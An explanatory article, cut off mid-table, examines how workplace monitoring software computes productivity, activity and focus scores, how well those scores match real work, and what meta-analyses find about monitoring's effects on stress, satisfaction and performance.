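These rules matter for the analyst preparing a budget, whose half-hour log includes a ten-minute pause with a report open. The table shows how much of the half hour counts as productive when the employer labels both the spreadsheet and the PDF reader as productive.

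| Idle rule | Label for chat | Minutes counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-minute threshold, whole pause discarded | Productive | 20 of 30 | 67% |
| 5-minute threshold, only the time past it discarded | Productive | 25 of 30 | 83% |
| 15-minute threshold | Productive | 30 of 30 | 100% |
| 5-minute threshold, whole pause discarded | Unproductive | 18 of 30 | 60% |

The analyst's behaviour is identical in all four rows. The score also depends on whether the software counts inactive time in the total. RescueTime and ActivTrak exclude it from both the total and the productive minutes, so the last row would be 18 minutes out of 20, or 90% instead of 60%.

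### Labels and weights

Most scores of this kind follow one general formula:

*score = 100 × (w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ) ÷ T*

Each *t* is the number of minutes in one category, each *w* is that category's weight from 0 to 1, and *T* is the total logged time. A product with only two labels gives productive time a weight of 1 and unproductive time a weight of 0, which produces the percentages in the table.

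Controlio's *Productivity Score* gives a version with five labels:

*score = 25 × (d + 2n + 3p + 4vp) ÷ (vd + d + n + p + vp)*

The letters stand for time in very distracting (vd), distracting (d), neutral (n), productive (p) and very productive (vp) applications. Multiplying by 25 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the analyst's employer labels the spreadsheet very productive, the PDF reader productive and chat distracting. If the software discards the whole pause, the score is 25 × (2 + 3×2 + 4×16) ÷ 20, which is 90. If it counts the pause as reading, the score is 25 × (2 + 3×12 + 4×16) ÷ 30, which is 85. The ten extra minutes of credited work lower the score because the PDF reader has a lower weight than the spreadsheet.

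Somebody chose these weights, and nothing in the log justifies them. They count an hour in a "productive" application as 45 minutes in a "very productive" one. RescueTime's *Understanding Your Data* uses equivalent weights and calls the labels behind them "a value judgment" that users should change if the defaults don't fit. RescueTime also tells users that scores in the high 50s are common. A weighted average can also give very different days the same score. A day split evenly between the most productive and the most distracting activities scores 50, and so does a day spent entirely on neutral ones.

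Another problem is that employees can lose credit for using software that nobody has labelled yet. RescueTime treats it as neutral and gives it half credit. ActivTrak counts it as "non-business time", along with social media and shopping, so an employee who spends a morning learning a new design tool could lose credit for the whole morning if an administrator hasn't labelled it.

Labels that vary by role are fairer than a single list for the whole company. Hubstaff gives the example of a recruiter, who would look unproductive on a general list because the job involves hours on LinkedIn. But role-based labels can't distinguish between different uses of the same application, so a chat about the budget gets the same label as one about lunch.

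Employers have applied similar weights to work that leaves no computer record. *The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score* (Kantor and Sundaram, 2022), a New York Times investigation, describes a points system for hospice chaplains at Allina Health, a nonprofit in Minnesota. A visit to a dying patient could earn as little as one point, taking part in a funeral earned 1.75, and a phone call to grieving relatives 0.25. Some chaplains said the points affected which patients they saw, because they could make many visits in one place at a nursing home. Allina's director of hospice said that workloads had become more balanced and patient satisfaction scores had risen.

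### Scores based on keyboard and mouse input

Some products also report an activity level, which measures how much someone uses the keyboard and mouse, regardless of the application. Hubstaff counts the seconds with input in a ten-minute block and divides by 600. According to *How activity levels are calculated?*, Monitask checks each ten-second period for input and reports the share of periods that had any. If someone presses one key every ten seconds for ten minutes, Hubstaff's formula gives 10% and Monitask's gives 100%.

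WebWork lets employers choose between several methods of scoring activity, most of which count 50 actions a minute as 100%. Suppose someone makes 500 keystrokes in one minute and then reads for nine minutes. WebWork's original method averages the keystrokes over the ten minutes, which gives a score of 100%. A newer method scores each minute separately, caps each score at 100% and averages them, which gives 10%. The newer method is now the default for new customers.

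In WebWork's "Strict" setting, the share of minutes with any input counts for 50% of the score, the intensity of the input for 40% and focus time for 10%. Despite its name, Strict can give someone who types lightly but steadily a higher score than the standard "Balanced" setting would. Scores under 30% appear in red and scores over 60% in green, unless the employer moves those cut-offs. The employer can't choose a different method for each role, so a programmer and a data-entry clerk in the same workspace get the same one.

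Vendors themselves warn against reading too much into these figures. Intelogos' *Activity KPI* says the ratio "tells you nothing about" what employees were doing. Monitask calls activity levels "a great way to see how productive a team member is", but adds that software developers can score lower because they spend a lot of time thinking. Hubstaff advises managers against setting an activity target because staff would start trying to look busy instead of doing good work. This advice is sensible, but a manager who sees scores in red and green may well treat green as the target.

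### How software measures focus

Focus scores use the pattern of switching between applications to estimate attention. ActivTrak calculates focused time by subtraction:

*focused time = productive time − collaboration time − multitasking time*

Time in chat and meeting software normally counts as collaboration, so an hour of difficult negotiation on a video call adds nothing to focused time. ActivTrak's *Insights Data Glossary* defines multitasking by "attention shifts". By default, the software records a shift when someone uses more than two productive applications or websites within a minute, for example by going from email to PowerPoint to Slack. It then counts work in the next three minutes as multitasking, to allow for "attention residue".

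A few seconds can change how this rule classifies work. The analyst left the report for chat at 09:27 and opened the spreadsheet at 09:28. If the message had taken 50 seconds instead of a minute, the analyst would have used three applications within one minute, and the next stretch of work on the budget would have counted as multitasking.

The time tracker Rize uses a looser rule. Its *Calculating Focus Time* says the program creates a focus session when someone spends about 75% of a period of at least 15 minutes in applications marked for focus. The analyst spent 28 of the 30 minutes (93%) in the spreadsheet and PDF reader, so if both are marked for focus, the whole half hour can count as focused. A rule that required 15 unbroken minutes in one application would count none of that time as focused, because the analyst's longest stretch was 12 minutes.

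ActivTrak's default goal is three focused hours a day. Employees who miss it because of collaboration or multitasking appear on a list titled "Coach - Low Focus". Someone whose job is to answer colleagues' questions could be on that list every week. But ActivTrak advises customers that the way people divide their time naturally varies by role, and employers can change the goal for each team.

### Comparing people with targets, their own past and each other

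A total such as 5.5 productive hours means little without a comparison. ActivTrak's default goal is seven productive hours a day, and it labels people "healthy" if they are within 20% of their goal. Someone with 5.5 hours is about 21% short and counts as "underutilized". The default goal was six hours in accounts created before 6 November 2024, so the same person would be about 8% short under that goal and count as healthy.

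ActivTrak describes this label as a measure of "employee engagement and well-being", but the software calculates it from productive hours. The default goal of seven productive hours is demanding. ActivTrak suggests ten minutes of breaks for every productive hour, so an employee who followed that advice would need 8 hours 10 minutes to reach the goal, plus any time spent on personal matters or unlabelled software.

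Anomaly detection looks for values that are unusual for a person or a group. Vendors use various methods, but a simple one is to calculate how far a new value lies from the average, relative to the normal variation:

*z = (new value − average) ÷ standard deviation*

The standard deviation measures how much the values usually vary. If an employee averages six active hours a day with a standard deviation of half an hour, a 4.5-hour day is three standard deviations below average and scores −3. This would trigger an alert in a system that flags scores at least 2 or 3 standard deviations from the average. For a colleague with the same average but a standard deviation of 1.5 hours, the same day would score only −1. People with regular habits are therefore more likely to trigger alerts when their day changes. An employee whose activity has been very low for a year triggers no alerts by staying at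 that level.

Comparing the first employee with a team gives a different score. If the team averages five hours with a standard deviation of one hour, a 4.5-hour day scores −0.5, which is unremarkable. The employer or vendor has to choose which comparison to use, because the right one can't be determined from the log.

According to Time Doctor's *"Activity Level" explained*, the program compares each person's keyboard and mouse activity with that of all Time Doctor users in the same applications, giving more weight to the applications where the person spends more time. This avoids comparing a salesperson on Zoom with a support agent typing in live chat, but it still compares a lawyer reading contracts with a secretary typing letters if both use the same word processor.

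Time Doctor rates about 5% of its users "Low" and another 5% "Very Low". It recalculates its norms every month, so if every user doubled their typing, roughly one in ten would still be rated "Low" or "Very Low".

Anomaly scores can also be hard to interpret without the underlying numbers. Teramind advertises its OMNI product with the finding that one user's "insider risk score increased by 25% over 30 days". That could mean a rise from 4 to 5 or from 60 to 75, which a security team would presumably treat very differently.

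### What the AI features do

Vendors use AI to label applications more quickly. With WorkTime, an administrator describes a team's duties and the AI suggests whether each application or website is productive for that team. A person reviews the suggestions, and the AI does not change existing labels. A label will probably be wrong if the description leaves out part of the job. WorkTime says its labels stay accurate as teams adopt new tools, but its product page gives no accuracy figures.

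AI can also interpret what is on the screen. Teramind's *Comprehensive Behavior Analysis* describes using text recognition to detect when someone views sensitive content for an unusually long time, which it treats as a security signal. Citrix's *Session Recording* documents AI that finds bank card numbers, medical diagnoses and other sensitive data in screen recordings. Finding a card number in an image is much easier than judging from the same image whether someone was working well.

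Other features summarise a person's work. WebWork's *AI Employee Monitoring Software* describes an add-on that analyses idle time, application use and other signals, then gives each employee one of five labels: Positive, Neutral, Attention Needed, Negative or Irregular Activity Risk. The manager gets a one-line summary and can click to see which factors influenced it. The page doesn't state what separates Neutral from Attention Needed, although WebWork promotes the feature as using "transparent rules, not personal bias". It also reports no test of the labels against the quality of anyone's work.

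A summary can hide the settings that produced it. Here are two invented summaries of the analyst's half hour:

- "Inactive for a third of the period and twice distracted by messages."
- "Worked on the budget throughout, reading a report and checking details with a colleague."

Both fit the log, but the first discards the whole pause and labels chat as a distraction, while the second assumes that the analyst was reading and that the messages concerned the budget. A manager who receives only the sentence can't tell that changing the idle threshold from 5 to 15 minutes would remove the phrase "inactive for a third of the period". Listing the factors, as WebWork does, helps only if the list includes the thresholds and labels as well as the signal names.

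Some vendors go further and claim their products can detect problems with how employees work. Teramind's *What is the Role of AI in Employee Monitoring?* says AI can pick out employees who are "always bouncing between tools without making progress". A record of app switches alone can't show whether an employee made progress.

Burnout detection is a common selling point. Teramind's *OMNI Overview Productivity* (2024) offers alerts on signs of burnout, and ActivTrak's *Employee monitoring software* says that activity data "reveals early signs of employee burnout" but cites no study to support this. Hubstaff is more cautious, saying only that activity below 20% for a long time might signal burnout or someone struggling with their role. To train a model that predicts burnout, a vendor would need to know which past workers had burned out, and activity logs don't contain that information. Training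 a model to predict resignations is easier because personnel records give the dates. An employer could look for patterns in the logs of people who later left, then search for those patterns among current staff. But a worker whose activity drops before leaving may have much the same logs as one who is caring for a sick parent.

MIT Technology Review's *This startup is using AI to give workers a "productivity score"* (2020) describes how software from Enaible, a Boston startup, learned which triggers, such as an email or phone call, led to which tasks, and how long those tasks took. It used this to give each person a score from 0 to 100. Tommy Weir, the company's chief executive, said the system didn't depend on the type of task, so in theory managers could compare people in different jobs. According to the article, it worked best for repetitive work such as customer service.

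Enaible's software also recommended ways to save time, such as automating a 40-second check that customer service workers performed 186,000 times a year. The claimed saving was 5,200 hours, but at 40 seconds each the checks took only about 2,070 hours. The larger figure may include other savings, though the article doesn't mention any.

AI can also score what workers say. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm, uses AI to grade staff's customer calls against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026). Unlike activity scores, these grades can reflect the content of the work, but someone still has to choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts.

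### Scores in pay, discipline and dismissal

Activity scores can affect pay directly. Kantor and Sundaram describe Carol Kraemer, a finance executive whose employer, ESW Capital, paid her $200 an hour, but only for time that its WorkSmart software counted as work. The software photographed the worker's face and screen once in every ten-minute block, at an unpredictable moment. A pause at the wrong moment could cost ten minutes' pay, or about $33 at Kraemer's rate, although some managers tolerated a few such lapses.

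Thinking, reading printouts and doing sums on paper didn't register, and Kraemer needed approval to claim that time. Kraemer said it took 55 or 60 hours at the computer to get 40 hours of pay. That reduces a $200 hourly rate to between $133 and $145. Former supervisors said the system had also exposed abuses, including workers using bots to imitate typing or secretly passing their assignments to cheaper workers. Kraemer sued Crossover, the firm that managed ESW's workers, for unpaid wages, and the case ended in a settlement.

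At UnitedHealth Group, activity scores affected pay through performance reviews. Jessica Hornig, who supervised about two dozen social workers and therapists there, told the New York Times that their laptops marked them as idle while they were counselling patients. Their reviews rated them from 1 to 5 on how long they were digitally engaged. Linda Eusebi, another employee whose pay depended partly on idle time, said a fault sometimes made her computer record idle time all night. Managers who couldn't fix the fault reminded staff to jiggle their mice during meetings. A company spokesman said the company considered several factors in evaluations and that no single measure could fully assess performance.

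Such errors can also affect pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* describes how monitoring tools record events such as breaks and performance flags, which personnel and payroll systems then combine. When an idle period appears as a missing hour on a payslip, the person handling the complaint may not know which threshold caused it.

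Discipline often starts with less than a formal warning. Patrick Baratta, who worked remotely for the research company AlphaBrook, said a manager asked why his score had dropped in one ten-minute period, when he had been in the bathroom. AlphaBrook's founder said the company would never assess anyone on ten minutes of work. Kantor and Sundaram report that Barclays sent staff messages such as "Not enough time in the Zone yesterday" and dropped them after an uproar. Employers can also automate the consequences, using Teramind to set rules that display a warning or lock the computer when someone has been idle too long.

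There is less evidence about dismissals. In 2020, Enaible marketed its scores as a way to identify which employees to keep during the economic slump. Weir argued that companies would lay people off anyway and could do so objectively or subjectively. Cori Crider, a lawyer and co-founder of the campaign group Foxglove, replied that such systems give a "veneer of objectivity" to someone's choices about what to prioritise. The article doesn't document anyone losing a job because of an Enaible score.

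*Bossware Comes To California*, an October 2026 report by research and labour organisations, drew on the experiences of 25 workers in jobs ranging from software engineering to cleaning. Víctor Sánchez, who leads one of those organisations, said in an interview for Lansing (2026), *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, that the report included dismissed workers who couldn't find out whom to appeal to. Dismissed workers can therefore have trouble challenging a system's output, but these accounts don't show how often employers fire desk workers over activity scores. An employer who did so could usually give poor performance as the reason.

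## How well the scores match the work done

A productivity score is valid if people with higher scores do more or better work. Checking this requires an independent measure of the same work, and desk jobs seldom have a good one. Beller, Orgovan and colleagues (2020) note in *Mind the Gap* that after more than 40 years of research there is no generally agreed way to define or measure software engineers' productivity.

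### Finding a standard

The obvious way to check a score is to compare it with the worker's output, which works when the units are much alike, as with routine invoices. Lines of code vary too much for this. Beller and colleagues, for example, describe a one-line fix that takes a week to find and solves a business-critical problem.

Output also leaves out quality. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records from 22,000 developers in which individual output rose. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than output. A score that matched output perfectly would not have shown this. But quality is hard to use as a standard because evidence of it often comes late. No one may notice a flaw in a contract until the parties have a dispute years later.

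When colleagues rate someone's work, they can take account of how hard a task was and who helped whom. But they also have favourites, and each sees only part of what the person does. If a manager has already seen the activity score, their rating is no longer an independent check on it.

Workers know what they were trying to do, so many studies ask them to rate themselves. These ratings are subject to bias, and they are hard to compare because people may use the same scale differently. Different self-reports can also conflict. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), which used responses from 2,898 engineers, 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of such tools, notes that what developers report may not match what they ship.

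According to *A Survey of Passive Sensing for Workplace Wellbeing and Productivity* (2022), researchers comparing different jobs often use psychologists' questionnaires about job performance, because the same behaviour can be good in one job and bad in another. An employer may want a consultant to spend time on the phone, for instance. But these questionnaires measure perceived performance, so they share some of the weaknesses of self-ratings.

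### Comparing logs with developers' own ratings

Beller and colleagues carried out one of the most direct tests. They invited 1,066 developers who worked on Microsoft Windows, and 81 took part. For five weeks, the researchers emailed them daily, asking them to rate their productivity that day from one to five stars. Participants could also tick statements about the day, such as "I slept well". The researchers collected 1,479 ratings.

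With the developers' consent, the researchers matched the ratings to records of how long each person spent in each type of application. The records covered both desktops and laptops and left out inactive time. The researchers also counted code contributions and reviews, and took meetings from calendars. They then fitted a series of linear models, which multiply each measure by a weight and add up the results:

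*predicted rating = baseline + (weight₁ × coding time) + (weight₂ × review time) + …*

The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each model explained. A perfect model would explain 100%.

| Information in the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Coding time | 7% |
| Time in all types of application | 9% |
| Application time and a separate baseline for each developer | 34% |
| Application time, baselines and the developers' statements about the day | 47% |

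Application time alone explained 9% of the variation in the developers' ratings, a correlation of about 0.3. Allowing for some people's habit of giving more stars than others raised this to 34%, but that habit doesn't show who gets more done. Adding calendar meetings to that model made no difference. Asking the developers about their day added the last 13 points, for a total of 47%. Travelling lowered a rating by almost a full star, and more interruptions than usual lowered it by about half a star. Beller and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that automatic measures explained almost half of the variation.

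A weak relationship could mean that the logs are a poor guide to productivity, that the ratings are, or both. The developers were also volunteers from one company. The percentages describe how well the models fitted the ratings used to build them, so predictions for new days would probably be less accurate.

Beller and colleagues say that comparisons between developers are not suitable for performance evaluation. They also report that Microsoft began investigating coding time as a key metric for some teams, including ways to increase it. Developers in the study tended to give higher ratings to days when they coded more. This gives some support to protecting their coding time, but none to ranking them by hours of coding.

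### Other tests against workers' ratings

Other studies of developers help explain why the relationship is weak. In *Software Developers’ Perceptions of Productivity*, developers described productive days as ones when they completed tasks without significant interruptions or switches, but developers whom researchers observed at work switched a great deal and still felt productive. DX's *Developers’ Diverging Perceptions of Productivity* quotes researchers who found that developers sometimes considered writing code unproductive, for instance when they were stuck. A monitoring product that labels a code editor "productive" would count all of that time as productive.

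Records of AI use are no better at measuring the work done. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared several measures of how developers used an AI coding tool with how productive they felt. The best measure was the share of suggestions they accepted, with a correlation of 0.24. It accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how productive they felt, so a dashboard that ranks teams by their use of Copilot may be a poor guide to their productivity.

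A 2026 study by Yu and colleagues covered 17 people and was not limited to programmers. Their model used 25 features of computer activity, including application categories, typing, pointer use and how fragmented a person's focus was. It summarised activity over the previous hour, day and week to predict seven self-rated scores from 0 to 6, including productivity. The researchers trained the model on earlier days and tested it on later days from the same people.

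The model's average squared error was 0.78, compared with 0.85 for guessing each person's own past average. The square roots give typical errors of about 0.88 and 0.92 points, so the activity data reduced the typical error by about 0.04 points. A few questionnaires would have allowed a prediction almost as good without any logging. These figures average over the seven scores, and the error for productivity alone may be higher or lower.

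### Inferring stress from typing and mouse use

Some researchers have tried to detect stress instead of productivity. This is plausible because stress affects muscles and attention, and both affect how people handle a mouse. Success in these studies depends heavily on whether the researchers tested their model on people whose data was not used to train it.

In *Detecting work stress in offices by combining unobtrusive sensors*, Koldijk, Neerincx and Kraaij had 25 people write reports and prepare presentations under normal conditions, under time pressure and with email interruptions. They recorded computer use, facial expressions, posture, heart activity and skin conductance. Their best model classified each minute of work as normal or stressful with 90% accuracy. Always answering "stressful" would have been right 62% of the time.

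However, the researchers had split the minutes at random, so the model trained on some minutes from a person's session and was tested on others from the same session. When they tested it on people left out of the training, accuracy fell to 59%, which is worse than always answering "stressful". For a similar model of mental effort, the correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.82 to 0.03. Computer use was also one of the weakest sources of data, giving 65.5% accuracy on its own even with the random split.

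Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, have tested whether computer use can reveal stress, both in a laboratory and in real offices. In *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection*, Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues simulated a group office with 90 people and tried to distinguish three levels of stress. Models using mouse and keyboard data did better than models using heart data, reaching an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.625 out of 1.

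Results were much weaker in the field. *One does not fit all* (Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues, 2025) followed 36 office employees for eight weeks. When a model was tested on people whose data it had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.078 with the stress they reported. Models trained separately for each person averaged 0.188 with mouse and keyboard data. The average rose to 0.296 when the researchers picked the best combination of algorithm and data. The paper describes the personal models as encouraging, which is fair for research, but a correlation of 0.3 is far too weak to show whether a particular employee is stressed at a given time. Employees would also have to keep reporting their stress for long enough to train a personal model.

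*Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2021), another field study from ETH Zurich, did find a pattern in 1,829 recordings from 70 employees over seven weeks. Stress was linked to the combination of mouse speed and accuracy, but not reliably to either alone. Stressed people tended to move the mouse quickly with many changes of direction, or slowly with few. But a difficult task could cause both the stress and the change in mouse use. A vendor's claim of "90% accuracy" also means little unless it states how common stress was. Only 10% of the reports in this study counted as stressed, so a program that never detected stress would be right 90% of the time.

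The largest experiment found almost no link between mouse movements and stress. Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking stress via the computer mouse?*, gave 994 people mouse tasks online. About half also had to do a hard counting exercise, which the researchers presented as part of an intelligence test. The best model classified people correctly 59% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and did so on only one of the four tasks. The hard exercise raised people's stress only slightly, so stronger stress might leave clearer traces.

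Jasmine Kerr, an ETH Zurich researcher, said her team wanted to help workers notice stress early and "not create a monitoring tool for companies", according to Medical Xpress' *Detecting stress in the office from how people type and click* (2023). EU law bans most uses of AI to infer emotions at work.

### Thresholds from five programmers

Thresholds for productivity and well-being can rest on very little evidence. For *EmoFit*, Patwardhan and Knapp (2016) installed a monitoring system on the computers of five programmers at four companies. The two programmers who said they were dissatisfied with their jobs typed fewer than 6,000 keystrokes in an eight-hour day and took ten or more breaks, while the other three typed more and took fewer breaks. Patwardhan and Knapp described these numbers as thresholds for low productivity and poor well-being.

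With five people, there was a one in ten chance that the two unhappy ones would be the two slowest typists by coincidence. The researchers also tried several other signals, including eye movements, which showed no pattern. They assessed productivity partly by the lines of code typed in a day, which goes up with keystrokes. Any time the programmer locked the computer counted as a "break", even for a meeting in another room. The researchers did not test either threshold on anyone else.

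Even so, the EmoFit paper proposed that managers could use the system to evaluate performance and to document the activity of programmers who were "performing tasks below expectations". It also said that frequent coffee or restroom breaks may indicate a lack of dedication. EmoFit was a small academic prototype, and there is no sign that commercial products took their thresholds from it. But a threshold of 6,000 keystrokes looks like a finding when it appears in a settings menu, and a buyer who never asks where a default came from could end up relying on a similar one.

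### Errors that fall on particular workers

Some errors in the scores are random and largely cancel out over a few months. Others push the same person's score in the same direction every day, so collecting more data doesn't reduce them.

People who do a lot of offline work will score too low however long the employer keeps recording. Comparing people only with others in the same job helps, but people with the same job title can do very different work. One accountant may enter transactions all day while another on the same grade explains the accounts to clients.

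Activity scores can also underrate disabled workers. Someone who dictates text may produce few keystrokes, and a blind employee who uses a screen reader may never touch the mouse. A person with chronic pain may work in short bursts with long pauses. A score based on keyboard and mouse input could rate all three as inactive even if they finish as much as their colleagues. This error is hard to estimate because a study of 17 or 81 volunteers is likely to include few people, if any, who use a particular aid. An employer can exempt a worker or adjust their settings, but the worker usually has to disclose the disability first.

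AI agents can make activity scores too high or too low. If an agent clicks and types in the browser on a worker's computer, software that can't tell this input from the worker's own will record the worker as busy even during lunch. If the agent runs on a remote server, an employee who has delegated a day's work to it in two sentences may look idle. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* points out that guessing from indirect signals whether a person used AI also produces both false positives and false negatives. Agents also weaken older evidence. Coding time was the best signal in Beller and colleagues' study, but a developer who now reviews an agent's code may finish more while spending less time coding.

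### When a score becomes a target

A measure that works reasonably well can stop working once people's pay depends on it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose analysts who type more also tend to finish more reports. If the employer starts to reward typing, the analysts will type more, but they won't necessarily finish more reports.

Much of this adjustment is not dishonest. People may read on screen instead of on paper, or put off a long phone call because it would count as idle time. UnitedHealth managers recommended mouse jiggling because of a software fault.

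Some of the mismatch between scores and work is deliberate. In 2024 the US bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees in its wealth and investment management business after reviewing allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. The dismissals became public through filings with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. Employers have good reason to treat faked records as misconduct, especially in a regulated business, but the filings did not show how much work those employees had done. People can simulate activity because they aren't working or because they have finished the day's work and don't want to appear away.

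Employers can respond with software that detects artificial input. This may catch some cheating, but it doesn't make genuine keystrokes a better measure of work.

### What logs can still show

Defenders of monitoring reply that logs can be useful even if they don't measure one person's productivity. *Objectively Measuring the Productivity of Knowledge Workers*, by the software vendor Scalable, lists patterns such as more activity after hours and shorter but more frequent meetings. Employers also use logs to find software they pay for but nobody opens.

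Activity logs are strong evidence of unused software, because they record directly whether anyone opened a program. The main risk is cancelling something that staff need only once a year, such as a tax package. Overload is harder to detect. Activity at 22:00 on most nights is good evidence that someone is using a work computer late, but it doesn't show why, and the log misses any extra work that a team does at home on paper. The log is still good enough to justify asking a team about its workload.

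Researchers can also validate a narrower measure than productivity. In *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow*, Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues (2023) used machine learning on Google's logs to find periods of related actions, which they took as a sign of focus. They checked the results against engineers' diaries and quarterly surveys and concluded that they could identify focused work. A focus score needs this kind of test, and a vendor with a simpler log would have to repeat it, because the study covered engineers at one company with unusually comprehensive logs. Even a validated focus score would not measure whether employees were focused on the right work.

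Averaging scores over a team removes much of the random error but not the systematic error. A team that spends its days on the phone will look inactive however large it is. Very large samples have the same problem. *New Research Indicates Large-Scale Employee Underperformance* (Sibayan, 2025) reports ActivTrak's estimate, based on activity data from 304,083 employees, that companies lose the equivalent of 130 workers for every 1,000 they employ. The average employee logged 6 hours 50 minutes of productive time a day, only ten minutes below ActivTrak's default goal of seven hours. That shortfall equals about 24 workers per 1,000, so the larger figure must come from some other comparison. The estimate also depends on which applications are labelled productive, and a larger sample doesn't make those labels more accurate.

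## Average effects on performance, stress and job satisfaction

Monitoring can change how people work even if its scores are inaccurate. Someone who knows that software counts idle minutes may take fewer breaks, type faster, worry more or resent the employer. Researchers have studied these reactions since the 1980s, mainly by comparing monitored and unmonitored workers. On average, monitored workers perform about as well as unmonitored ones but report slightly more stress and slightly lower job satisfaction.

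### How a meta-analysis works

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies. Studies of monitoring use different tasks and questionnaires, so researchers first convert each result into a common measure, usually the correlation coefficient *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive *r* for stress means that monitored people tend to be more stressed, a negative *r* means that they tend to be less stressed, and 0 means neither.

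The researchers then average the results, giving larger studies more weight. In a simple version, the weight is the number of participants, *n*:

*average r = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)*

Suppose an experiment with 100 students gives an *r* of 0.30 and a study of 900 office workers gives 0.05. The plain average is 0.175, but the average weighted by sample size is 0.075. Researchers also calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how precise the average is. If the range includes zero, the true average could be zero.

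Combining studies reduces the influence of chance but doesn't remove faults the studies share. Morris (2023) warns that meta-analysts are usually far removed from the original data, and that they depend on incomplete reports and possibly a skewed sample of findings.

### What the two main meta-analyses found

The larger of the two is by Daniel Ravid, a management researcher at the University of New Mexico, and colleagues. The version published in 2022 covers 94 samples and 23,461 people, including call-centre staff, office workers and police officers on patrol. Scientific American reports that it found no correlation between monitoring and performance, but that every type of monitoring tended to increase stress.

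*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, an earlier version from 2020 by Ravid, White and colleagues, combined 73 samples with 17,512 people. The table gives its results comparing monitored with unmonitored people. The researchers adjusted the correlations for unreliable measurement, which raised the figure for stress from 0.17 to 0.19.

| Outcome | Samples | Average *r* | 95% interval |
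|---|---|---|---|
| Stress and strain | 21 | 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Performance, all kinds | 37 | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.12 |
| Task performance | 26 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Contextual performance, such as helping colleagues | 9 | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.11 |
| Learning | 5 | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
| Motivation and engagement | 7 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.17 |
| Attitudes, all kinds | 21 | −0.08 | −0.18 to 0.03 |
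| Job satisfaction | 11 | −0.02 | −0.12 to 0.08 |
| Fairness and justice | 10 | −0.04 | −0.16 to 0.09 |
| Commitment | 7 | −0.10 | −0.37 to 0.18 |
| Sense of privacy invasion | 4 | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Autonomy | 3 | −0.12 | −0.33 to 0.10 |
| Support | 3 | 0.22 | −0.32 to 0.76 |

The link with stress is the most precise. Monitoring had a small positive link with task performance, but performance as a whole showed no clear gain, and the larger 2022 version found no correlation. Ravid and colleagues advise against generalising from the result for motivation, because most of those studies concerned continuous monitoring used to appraise performance. Kalischko and Riedl found in their review that motivation rose mainly in simple, repetitive tasks.

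Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, narrowed 9,617 search results to 63 studies containing 70 separate samples. They added counterproductive work behaviour as an outcome. This is deliberate conduct that breaks an organisation's norms, such as withholding effort or wasting resources. The last column of the table converts each *r* into a more familiar form, explained below.

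| Outcome | Samples | People | Average *r* | 95% interval | Pairs in which the monitored worker scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 44% |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 56% |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 49% |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 55% |

Siegel and colleagues publicly registered a prediction that monitoring would improve performance before they began. Their result contradicted it, so they are very unlikely to have chosen their methods to find no benefit. They also found no sign that small studies with striking results had distorted the averages.

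Earlier reviews were more favourable to monitoring. Carroll (2006) combined studies of monitoring used to give workers feedback and found a positive correlation with performance. A 2019 meta-analysis by Backhaus, which Siegel's team set out to update, also found a positive link. Whether a review finds a benefit therefore depends partly on which studies it includes.

Monitoring is positively correlated with counterproductive behaviour, even though some employers monitor staff to prevent it. Siegel's team favour the explanation that workers who take monitoring as a sign of distrust may retaliate. But nearly all of these samples came from real workplaces rather than experiments, so the correlation could also arise because employers that already have trouble with time-wasting have more reason to install monitoring.

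### How large the effects are

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. The correlation between monitoring and stress is 0.11, so differences in monitoring account for about 1.2% of the variation in stress. The rest goes with other factors, such as workload, managers, health and home life.

The percentages in the table come from a different calculation. Imagine two equally large groups, one monitored and one not, whose stress levels follow bell curves of the same width. The gap between the group averages, in standard deviations, is:

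*gap = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) = 0.22 ÷ 0.994 = 0.22*

With a gap of 0.22, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. An employer or a union representative therefore can't assume that a particular monitored worker is more stressed than a particular unmonitored one.

Small average effects can still matter when millions of people experience them. Siegel's team go further and argue that the long-term consequences are "probably severe", because employees may be monitored for hours a day over many years. They could be right, but their averages don't establish this, because most of the studies did not follow people for years. The harm could fade as people get used to the software or grow as they tire of it.

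The interval for performance is narrow and includes zero. Its upper end, an *r* of 0.03, corresponds to a gap of only 0.06 standard deviations. An employer that expects a large gain from monitoring alone would need a reason to think its workplace differs from the average one in these studies.

### Laboratory and field studies

Siegel's team also compared laboratory studies with field studies, which take place in real workplaces. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

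| Outcome | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
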